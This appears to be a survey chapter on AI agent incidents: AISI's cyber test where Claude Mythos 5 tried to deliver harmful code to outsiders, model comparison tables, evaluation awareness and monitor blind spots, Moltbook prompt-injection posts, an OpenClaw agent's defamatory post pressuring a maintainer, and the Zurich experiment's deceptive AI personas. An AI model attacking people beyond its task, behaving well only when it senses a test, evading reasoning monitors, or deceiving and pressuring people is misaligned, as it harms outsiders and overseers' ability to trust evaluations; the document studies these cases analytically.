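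Training could produce this habit without anyone intending it. If an agent is rewarded only for completing its task, one that decides a person is simulated and carries on will sometimes succeed where a more careful agent stops. Training will then favour the reasoning that let it carry on, much as a reward for approval favours flattery. This is a hypothesis, and AISI lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to test it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly agrees, attributing this incident and three earlier ones to motivated reasoning, a willingness to do harm for a narrow task, and failures of operational security.

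### Why newer Claude models attacked less

AISI also tested whether the behaviour was limited to one run. It generated 100 varied cybersecurity scenarios, simulated everything in them, and ran eight models through each scenario two to five times. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the task and, for runs in which it did not, the main explanation recorded in its written reasoning.

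| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
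| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 might attack where the attack is easier, because it mostly stopped when it expected difficulty. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs reached the text limit before they finished.

Only Anthropic's models improved. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and rose again with GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes AISI's test of that model before its release.

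Anthropic's newer models also did better in the company's own replays. Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model began the attack in 0% to 13% of runs. These models had to continue from text that Mythos 5 had written, so they may not have behaved as they would have when continuing from their own.

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement. AISI, however, cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of the simulated runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it said 45% of the time that its conduct was being tested. The newer Claude models did both much more often, and AISI found that models which recognise this kind of test generally do not attack.

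Simple arithmetic shows what the second explanation requires. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test, and attacks at a rate u when it does not. If it recognises a share s of the tests, the measured attack rate is

R = (1 − s) · u

If training had changed nothing, u would still be about 60% for Mythos 5.1, as it was for Mythos 5. To bring R down to 0.3%, Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise 99.5% of the tests. That is possible, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it and the simulated scenarios had a common design, but 99.5% is a very high rate, so some real improvement seems likely.

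A mixture of the two would still be a problem. If Mythos 5.1 recognised 90% of the tests, then u would be 3%. That is far below 60% but ten times the rate AISI measured, and people outside a test would face the 3% rate.

The replays are another reason for caution, because Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 often continued the attack when AISI placed them in the middle of the July run, even though they almost never delivered harmful code in the simulated scenarios. One possible explanation is that a record from a real run looks less like a test of conduct. It may also be harder for a model to abandon an attack than to decide against starting one, which would matter for an agent that takes over another agent's unfinished work.

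Several experiments could help show whether the improvement comes from better training or from the model recognising the test. Researchers could remove the clues that reveal a test. As recognition falls, the attack rate should stay low if training explains the improvement and rise if recognition does. Comparing runs in which the model did and did not mention a test is easier but less reliable, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways. Anthropic could also suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test, which outside testers usually cannot do, and see whether the model behaves worse.

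### How often models recognise tests

Models also often recognize that they are being tested in evaluations other than AISI's. Anthropic checks for this in its automated audits, where an investigator uses tools that read a model's internal activity and a judge model scores each transcript. A score of at least 6 out of 10 means that the recognition seems to have affected something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of its transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

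These figures are more worrying than a count of suspicious remarks because they cover cases where recognizing a test changed the model's behavior. But they don't give the direction or size of the effect. On LessWrong, cheema argues that Anthropic should measure both, and describes an ideal called "evaluation invariance", in which a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Evaluators would not need to hide their tests from such a model.

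A model that doesn't mention testing may still be able to tell that it is being tested. When asked, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 could both distinguish tests from real use, although the Opus model brought up testing less often unprompted.

An agent may still behave badly when it recognizes that a test is simulated. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of AISI's simulated runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated, yet it tried to deliver harmful code in 32% of runs. Only 11% of runs lacked such a statement, so at least 21% contained both the statement and the attack. An agent that believes no real person is involved has less reason to hold back, so its test results may overstate the danger in real use. The results may instead understate the danger if the agent behaves well because it believes someone is examining its conduct. A single measure of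 "awareness" that combined these beliefs could hide their opposite effects.

Agents also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected the models to the open internet. Such cases seem to be rare. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, and found no others as severe, although it relied on automated filters and on Claude to review what they flagged.

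Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found models expressing the belief that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. At that rate, agents would express this belief in about 7,600 of every million real tasks. Most of these cases would be harmless, but an agent that takes people for simulations may treat them as Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators take bad conduct seriously even when a model correctly says that nothing in the test is real.

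### AISI's own part, and what it changed

AISI acknowledged in its August report that "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour". It had allowed unrestricted internet access when models were less capable and had not reconsidered this quickly enough. It had also assumed that models trained to behave well would not need to be told to leave strangers alone. AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot estimate how likely such conduct is elsewhere. Those conditions differ from handling a customer's complaint, because a cybersecurity challenge invites an agent to attack something.

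Outside experts disagreed about how badly AISI had erred. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in this and similar incidents at AI companies was a lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice". Anthropic defends its public products by saying that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a similar model for general use, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That is plausible, but nobody has reported testing those safeguards on this run.

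After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, and promised to check that tasks can be solved by the intended route. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and reviewed how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its testing. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is to review the incident.

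The controls on internet access are the most dependable of these changes, because they work whatever the agent believes. This case also shows that if a monitor relies on an agent's written reasoning, the agent will look harmless when it concludes, sincerely or conveniently, that its target is simulated. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in an earlier incident for this reason. A monitor that looks for actions, such as creating an account or messaging an outsider, would not depend on the agent's explanation.

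Safer tests are also easier for a model to detect. Without the internet, AISI has to simulate the outside world, and GPT-6 Astra usually detected the simulation. Testers therefore need simulations that are closer to real use if they want to see realistic behaviour without putting strangers at risk.

### Building tests from real conversations

One remedy is to build tests from real events. A developer takes records of real use, removes personal details, and has a new model continue from some point in each record. These records contain spelling mistakes, abandoned requests and irrelevant details that invented scenarios tend to lack, so the model has fewer clues that it is in a test. In September 2026, OpenAI used traffic from its internal coding agents to simulate the deployment of GPT-6.1 Sol and forecast misaligned behaviour. AISI's replays of the July run are a small example of the same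 approach.

The method works best for a single reply. Once a new model answers differently from the old one, the rest of the record no longer fits, and someone has to invent what happens next. In a coding task, this means making up the results of the agent's actions, which GPT-6 Astra often detected, and in a social task it means making up the other person's replies. Stopping after one reply would avoid this but miss faults that appear later in a conversation, as most of the sycophantic failures in Pulipaka and colleagues' test did.

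Ordinary records also contain few serious incidents, so a random sample can easily miss a rare failure, just as a small A/B test can. Developers are more likely to catch one if they start from records in which something nearly went wrong, for example because a task was impossible or a person refused to cooperate. They would need to keep such records and be able to find them. People who confide in a chatbot may also not want their private conversations used in tests.

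## OpenClaw and Moltbook: agents released to the public without stages

OpenClaw is free software that lets anyone run a personal AI agent, and Moltbook is a social network for such agents. Neither had a staged rollout. The agent in AISI's test reached strangers because the institute had left the test connected to the internet, whereas OpenClaw's users connected their agents on purpose, often with little idea of what the agents would do there.

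The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025, under another name. The program runs on the owner's computer or a rented server and uses a language model such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. Owners write to it through an ordinary messaging app. It can read files, send email, run commands and use its own accounts on websites.

An OpenClaw agent keeps its memory in text files, which it reads at the start of each session. One of them, SOUL.md, describes its personality, and the default version contains an invitation for the agent to rewrite the file as it learns who it is. A timer called a "heartbeat" wakes the agent at intervals, so it can act without a message from its owner. Owners can install "skills", which are instructions for particular tasks, often written by strangers.

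*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that OpenClaw had more than 360,000 stars (bookmarks by users) on GitHub by May 2026, making it the sixth most-starred project there. Stars measure interest rather than use, and nobody has a reliable count of running agents.

### How many agents, and how many people

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026. It works like Reddit, except that only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote, while people read. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours, and that by 31 January the site was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) records that Moltbook's homepage later advertised more than 2.8 million agents.

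These registration figures mean little. A simple program could have registered millions more agents, as the security company Wiz explains in *Hacking Moltbook*. Wiz saw the site's database when the site still claimed 1.5 million agents, and found about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Counts of active agents are much lower. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found about 185,000 active agents behind more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) found that only 34,905 agents posted anything in the first 12 days, and most of those posted fewer than ten times.

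It is harder to tell how much of the content people wrote or steered. Moltbook at first had no way to check whether a poster was an AI, and the instructions that owners give their agents are private. Li therefore looked at timing. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person who prompts it will do so at odd moments. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation,

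CoV = s / m

where m is the average gap between an author's posts and s is the standard deviation of those gaps. Suppose one agent posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. Its CoV is about 0.2. Another posts after gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 12 and 3 hours, which have the same average but a CoV of about 1.2.

Li's data covered 226,938 posts over 14 days, but only 9,838 authors had posted at least five times, the minimum for the method. Li classed 15.3% of these authors as autonomous (CoV below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (CoV above 1.0). The rest fell in between.

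The method can misclassify accounts, because unreliable hosting can make an agent's timing irregular and an owner can dictate an advertisement that the agent then posts on schedule. Li mainly checked the method using a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent needed new credentials. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterward, 87.7% had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that accounts run by people came back first. But reconnecting any agent took a person, so a quick return shows that the owner was attentive, not that the owner wrote the posts. Li also reports that the share of regular posters rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% just after it, and attributes this to regular agents resuming before people did, which conflicts with the first explanation. The figures are good evidence that people steered a large part of Moltbook, but not a reliable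 measure of how much.

In a cruder case of manipulation, four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments in Li's earlier data, almost entirely on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes all four accounts to one operator, although their comments were more varied than those of other accounts.

### The exposed database

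Schlicht had an AI tool write all of Moltbook's code. Within minutes of browsing the site, Wiz's researchers found that anyone could read its entire database. The database held 35,000 email addresses, thousands of private messages between agents, and the API keys of all 1.5 million agents. An API key works like a password for a program, so anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent. Some of the private messages also contained keys to other companies' services.

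Outsiders could also change the database. Wiz tested this by editing a live post, and could still edit posts after Moltbook's first repair. This was more dangerous than the leak, because thousands of agents read those posts and might act on them. It also means nobody can be sure who wrote any particular post from those days.

### Hostile posts and how far they travelled

An agent that reads a forum may mistake a stranger's post for an instruction from its owner. Security researchers call text written to exploit this a prompt injection. *When Agents Talk* (2026) gives examples from Moltbook, including posts that urged agents to install a skill from an outside site, vote for something immediately or hand over their keys. One post offered free access to a paid Claude model as a "gift". Two apparent spam campaigns on 31 January together produced 7,179 hostile, manipulative or deceptive posts.

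Estimates of how common such material was depend on the definition.

- *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites a study of 44,000 posts that classed 27% as harmful.
- Manik's study, *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), found language urging some action in 18.4% of posts, as *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports. Plenty of harmless advice would meet that description.
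- Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, examined 137,485 posts from nine days. Social engineering, which works by persuasion or trickery, made up 31.9% of the attacks they identified, and prompt injection 3.7%.

Zhang and colleagues also found that hostile posts attracted six times as much engagement as normal ones. That figure does not measure how often agents obeyed the posts, because it also counts replies that warn others about a scam. Researchers also cannot tell from public posts whether an agent went on to run a command on its owner's computer, so these studies do not establish how often the attacks worked. Agents did leak secrets in public. Brach and colleagues found passwords, API keys and recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets in a set of 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments.

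False and hostile claims seem to have spread mainly by repetition. In *Behind the Prompt* (2026), 32.9% of 370,737 posts were exact duplicates, including the title. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, so agents rarely had conversations in which one could persuade another. Hostility did not build up much. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) examined almost 2.9 million posts and found that negative posts drew more replies, but the replies were mostly neutral and negativity showed little sign of carrying over from day to day. This is milder than the copied cheating in Vaid's experiments, where agents worked on a shared task and saw that cheating brought an advantage. However, a malicious instruction can do damage the first time an agent reads it, even if it never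 spreads to another agent.

Moltbook's text could also end up in the training data of later models. Brach and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-14B on it, and the model's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. Training on the same amount of Reddit text lowered accuracy to 21.4%, so most of the drop probably came from training on forum posts, whether people or agents wrote them. Brach and colleagues judged Moltbook to be more of a "harmless slopocalypse" than a catastrophe, but warned of rarer and more serious risks.

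### The stories about agents plotting

Within days, people were sharing screenshots of Moltbook in which agents declared humanity obsolete, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and proposed a secret language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". A cryptocurrency named after the site rose more than 1,800% in a day, so some people had a financial reason to keep the excitement going.

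Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches AI risk, investigated several of the most popular screenshots. Li reports that Stewart traced some to people's marketing accounts and found that others showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. Li then searched for the earliest post on each of six popular themes and compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown.

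| Theme | Timing of the first author's posts | Fall in its share of posts after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold |
| Talk of "my human" | Could not be classified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Could not be classified | 1.6-fold |

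Li concludes that people overwhelmingly drove these stories. The table supports only the weaker claim that no theme clearly began with an autonomous agent. Every theme became less common, even "my human", a phrase Li traces to Moltbook's instructions to agents, so a decline does not prove that people were behind a theme. The timing of a theme's first author is also only indirect evidence about who wrote one post.

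The press accounts were misleading even if agents wrote every word. Hostility to humans appeared in 0.43% of posts before the shutdown, and Zhang and colleagues counted 21 friendly expressions about humans for each hostile one. But on a day with 43,000 posts, 0.43% is about 185 posts, enough for a week of alarming headlines. Readers who saw only the screenshots couldn't tell how rare such posts were. The language models behind the agents were also trained on a great deal of science fiction about rebellious machines, so a post in that style is weak evidence of a plan.

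Some of the debunking overstated the human role. Fortune (2026) quoted Gal Nagli of Wiz saying the network "was largely humans operating fleets of bots". The database showed who owned the agents, but a person with 88 agents probably doesn't write all their posts. Li's 54.8% is the share of frequent authors whose posts were irregularly timed, but Scott Shambaugh, whose case comes next, cited it as the share of Moltbook's activity that came from people posing as bots.

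### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small change that would make the code faster. Shambaugh explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he closed the proposal because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and because he had set the task aside for beginners to learn on. The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked him by name. Willison (2026) also described the exchange at the time.

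The agent had researched Shambaugh, and its post presented the rejection as prejudice and, he says, included invented facts. He believes the post was meant to shame him into accepting the code, which would make it manipulation as well as defamation. He informally estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog.

The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written. He suspects that a chatbot made them up because it could not read his blog, which blocks AI tools. Ars Technica admitted that AI had produced the quotations, withdrew the article and apologised.

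The agent's operator came forward anonymously a few days later in a statement that Shambaugh published. The operator called the project a "social experiment" in whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and claimed to have given it little guidance, usually five to ten words at a time, such as "you respond, dont ask me". According to the statement, the operator did not order the attack or read it before it appeared, and afterwards told the agent only to act more professionally. The Decoder reports that the operator also apologised to Shambaugh. The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

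The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right, but also not to be "an asshole". The file didn't mention retaliation or contain any of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

How far the agent acted alone is still uncertain, because the evidence is of very different quality.

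| Evidence | How well established |
|---|---|
| The agent's account proposed the code and published the attack | Public record |
| The account was active day and night for 59 hours, with the attack eight hours in | Public record, compiled by Shambaugh |
| The operator neither ordered nor read the attack | The operator's word only |
| The SOUL.md file is the one the agent used that day | The operator's and the agent's word |
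| The agent decided on the attack by itself | Inference |

Nobody stays awake for 59 hours, so software must have produced most of the activity. But the operator could have sent the agent a message at any point, and has an obvious interest in denying it. Shambaugh pointed out early on that the activity record could not show whether this had happened. After the operator's statement, he estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. These are one well-informed person's estimates. The operator has since deleted the agent's machine, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), so the records that might have settled the question are probably gone.

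Even if the agent chose the attack, it is unclear where its combative character came from. The operator may have written the file that way, or the agent may have made itself more aggressive by editing it. The operator did not know when the line about not backing down appeared, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on.

Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference whether the agent acted alone or its operator wanted the attack, since either way personal attacks are now easy to carry out and hard to trace. That is true for the victim, but the difference matters for prevention. If the agent acted alone, a rule that a person must approve each public post would probably have stopped it. If the operator wanted the attack, the rule would have achieved nothing, and only the risk of being identified and held responsible might have deterred them.

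### The missing steps and who could have taken them

Almost none of the staged rollout that Feng and colleagues recommend took place here.

| Missing step | What happened | Who could have taken it |
|---|---|---|
| A small first group | Moltbook accepted any agent from the start | Schlicht |
| A security review before launch | Outsiders found the open database in minutes | Schlicht |
| Limits on registering and posting | One person could run thousands of accounts | Schlicht |
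| Safe default settings | New installations could reach too much | OpenClaw's maintainers |
| Checks on skills | Many skills had security flaws | Whoever runs the skill marketplace |
| Human approval of public posts | MJ Rathbun's operator told it not to ask | The operator, or OpenClaw's maintainers by default |
| Monitoring of the agent's conduct | No company saw everything MJ Rathbun did | Operators, GitHub and the model companies, each in part |

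The first three steps were ordinary precautions for a website with one owner, and OpenClaw being open software does not excuse skipping them. Moltbook's open database would have been present even in a trial with ten users, although small trials can miss rare harms, as happened with the ChatGPT update.

OpenClaw is a harder case, but its maintainers could have turned off unsupervised posting by default and limited the program to part of the computer until they had more experience with it. Many owners, particularly those without technical knowledge, would have kept those settings. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) notes that AI agents often start out with excessive privileges and controls exposed to the internet. The skills also needed attention, as the technology company Cisco found at least one vulnerability in 26% of about 31,000 public agent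 skills, according to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026).

But defaults restrict only the people who keep them, and anyone can copy open software, remove a restriction and publish the result. By early March 2026, GitHub users had made 47,700 copies of OpenClaw, and *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) lists many separate programs of the same kind, including one for Android phones. OpenClaw's developers also cannot roll back a release as OpenAI did, because they can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it.

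Companies that supply the models have some control, because most agents send them every request and they can refuse requests or close accounts. But MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, so none of them saw everything the agent did, and if an owner runs a downloaded model at home, no supplier sees anything. Sites where agents act, such as GitHub, can suspend an account whatever software is behind it, but by then the post is already public.

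*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls for researchers, developers, deployers and regulators to act together, and identifies tracing an agent's actions as an unsolved problem. Without tracing, these groups can do little about an operator who ignores them. Shambaugh wants agents to identify themselves, operators to be liable for them, and platforms to enforce both. Honest operators would probably comply, but a malicious one could still present the agent as a person.

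### The case for releasing early

Defenders of open release argue that it exposed faults quickly. Wiz's report is fairly sympathetic to Moltbook. It says security in a new kind of product improves through repeated repair, and argues for building safer settings into AI coding tools instead of slowing their use. Just over three hours after Wiz first made contact, Moltbook had closed all the holes Wiz had found. Open code and public posts also let outsiders investigate without asking permission, which is how so many studies appeared within weeks.

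Some of these faults would have been hard to find in a small trial. The flood of comments on 5 February happened because Moltbook had become worth manipulating, and a closed test with friendly users would not have attracted spammers or cryptocurrency promoters. Shambaugh's case also depended on an agent meeting a real person who refused it.

The argument is much weaker for the database, which any competent reviewer could have checked before launch. It also doesn't account for harm to people who hadn't accepted the risk. Owners who joined Moltbook knowingly took some risk, but Shambaugh had never agreed to take part in an experiment. And finding a fault is only useful if someone fixes it, which Schlicht could do for Moltbook in an evening because he controlled the only copy.

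### What changed afterwards

Moltbook reset every agent's key before it reopened on 3 February. Later that month it introduced a reverse CAPTCHA, a puzzle that a language model can solve quickly and a person cannot. The puzzle keeps out people who have no AI to solve it, but it doesn't show that an AI decided what to write, because a person can have an AI solve it and then post whatever they like. Li found that the four accounts behind a third of the comments had almost disappeared by 10 February, and attributes this to action by the platform.

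Meta, which has experience fighting fake accounts, bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 and moved the site's team into its own AI division. In June, Moltbook reported that 206,839 of its nearly 2.9 million registered agents, or about 7%, were "human-verified", meaning they had a verified person behind them.

Steinberger announced in February that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after OpenClaw. In March the Chinese government restricted its use by state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. The foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August with easier installation, which made OpenClaw available to less experienced users. However, the feature that isolates untrusted code was still off by default, and the program still stored passwords unencrypted.

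MJ Rathbun's GitHub account became inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. Shambaugh also asked GitHub to keep the account online to preserve a public record.

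## The Zurich experiment on Reddit: undisclosed AI persuasion and public trust

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI agents that posed as people on the Reddit forum r/changemyview. They wanted to find out whether language models could change minds in ordinary online discussion, and they did not tell the forum's almost four million users about the experiment.

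On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta". The researchers therefore had a ready-made measure of persuasion.

### What the accounts did

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' unsigned draft, describes how their software selected new posts that a model could answer without recent knowledge and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. The software then wrote 16 candidate replies, had a language model judge them in a knockout tournament, and waited at least ten minutes before posting the winner.

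| Condition | What the model used | Replies that earned a delta | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post and a profile of its author | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, after training on earlier replies that had won deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comparison | Ordinary members' replies | 3% | 2–3% |

To build the profiles, another model read each poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the model's instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

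The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. In some of them, the AI claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, or a worker at a domestic violence shelter. These claims were deceptive and also manipulative, because readers can check a statistic but few would ask a stranger to prove that he was raped.

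The researchers say they read every comment to make sure that none was harmful. They approved comments that used these identities, so they apparently did not consider an invented trauma harmful.

### How the experiment came out

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told members on 26 April. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the moderators wrote in their announcement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), that they would have refused permission if asked. They also complained that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" approved by the university's ethics commission to personalised ones without consulting the commission again.

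The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. At first it also defended publication, arguing that the project yielded important insights and posed minimal risk. Outside researchers disagreed. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

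Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The university then told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish. It added that its ethics committee had advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding.

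Reddit had removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service, but 13 were still active when the moderators published their list. Lee said the company had not known about the experiment. Its monitoring had caught individual accounts but had not shown that they belonged to one operation.

### Whether the test had to be secret

The researchers argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They had a point about realism, since paid volunteers know that someone is studying them, and they read arguments they might otherwise skip.

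Researchers can hide some facts from people who have agreed to take part. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, but all of them had consented to the research. The Zurich team could have asked the moderators to invite members to a trial period in which some replies might come from AI. Members would have been more suspicious than usual, making the test somewhat less realistic, but nobody would have been an unwitting subject.

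The moderators pointed to another alternative used by OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. This method avoids experimenting on members, but it is only a partial substitute because it cannot record how a real poster responds to a new argument.

The secrecy is even harder to defend because the experiment included no accounts that openly identified themselves as AI, so the researchers cannot tell whether hiding this made the replies more persuasive. They also did not randomly vary the invented identities, so nobody can separate the effect of a false life story from that of the argument.

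### What the draft results cannot show

The draft paper reports that the AI succeeded at three to six times the human rate. However, the researchers compared the best of 16 AI drafts, written for selected posts, with everything that ordinary members wrote, including hasty replies, and did not randomly assign posts to human repliers. They also compared the AI with individual members who had commented at least 30 times in a year, and its generic replies still ranked in the 98th percentile. This comparison is fairer, but the members had chosen which posts to answer.

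The researchers also dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts they had commented on, analysing only the 478 that nobody later deleted. If the three groups were about equal in size, these posts produced roughly 70 deltas. Even if none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the rate would be 6.6% (70 of 1,061), more than twice the human rate. The AI replies were therefore probably more persuasive than the average member's, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

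Replies personalised by profiling the posters did only about one percentage point better than generic ones, and the ranges overlap almost completely.

A delta is also weak evidence of a lasting change in opinion. Someone may award one for a clever point and still hold their original opinion a week later, and the researchers did not follow up with anyone.

The draft notes that no user raised concerns that AI had written the comments, and treats this as a sign that AI is hard to detect. But some members may have been suspicious and kept quiet because the forum's Rule 3 discourages them from accusing each other of being fake. The moderators had to explain that the rule did not apply to discussion of these accounts.

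### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Large controlled experiments provide firmer evidence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 0–100 scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

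| Change to the chatbot | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 |

The largest gain in the table came from OpenAI's ordinary product training, which presumably wasn't meant to make the model better at politics. A company can therefore make a model more persuasive without noticing, just as it can make one more sycophantic.

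A small open model also became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o when the most persuasive of several replies was chosen, much as in the Zurich experiment. Some models of this size run on a laptop, so restrictions imposed by the largest AI companies would not stop someone from using one.

The fairest test of profiling compares the same model with and without personal information, and the evidence from such comparisons is mixed. The Zurich and UK experiments found little benefit from personalisation, but the Zurich draft cites earlier studies in which it significantly improved persuasion. EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion* describes an experiment in which people who debated a version of GPT-4 that had their personal information changed their minds far more often than people who debated humans. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the information, because AI may outperform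 humans without it.

The number of factual claims explained much more of the persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checks, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

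The falsehoods probably did not make the model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors more likely arise because a model that has to produce many claims runs out of good ones. Developers might therefore be able to remove the errors without losing the persuasive effect. But if they reward only persuasion, nothing in the training pushes the model towards accuracy.

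### AI against expert persuaders

The 2026 experiments compared AI with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the humans. Random members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters by 8.3, and AI by about 13. After coaching from the same AI, the debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points, but this improvement was not statistically significant.

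AI's advantage came largely from speed and length. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters.

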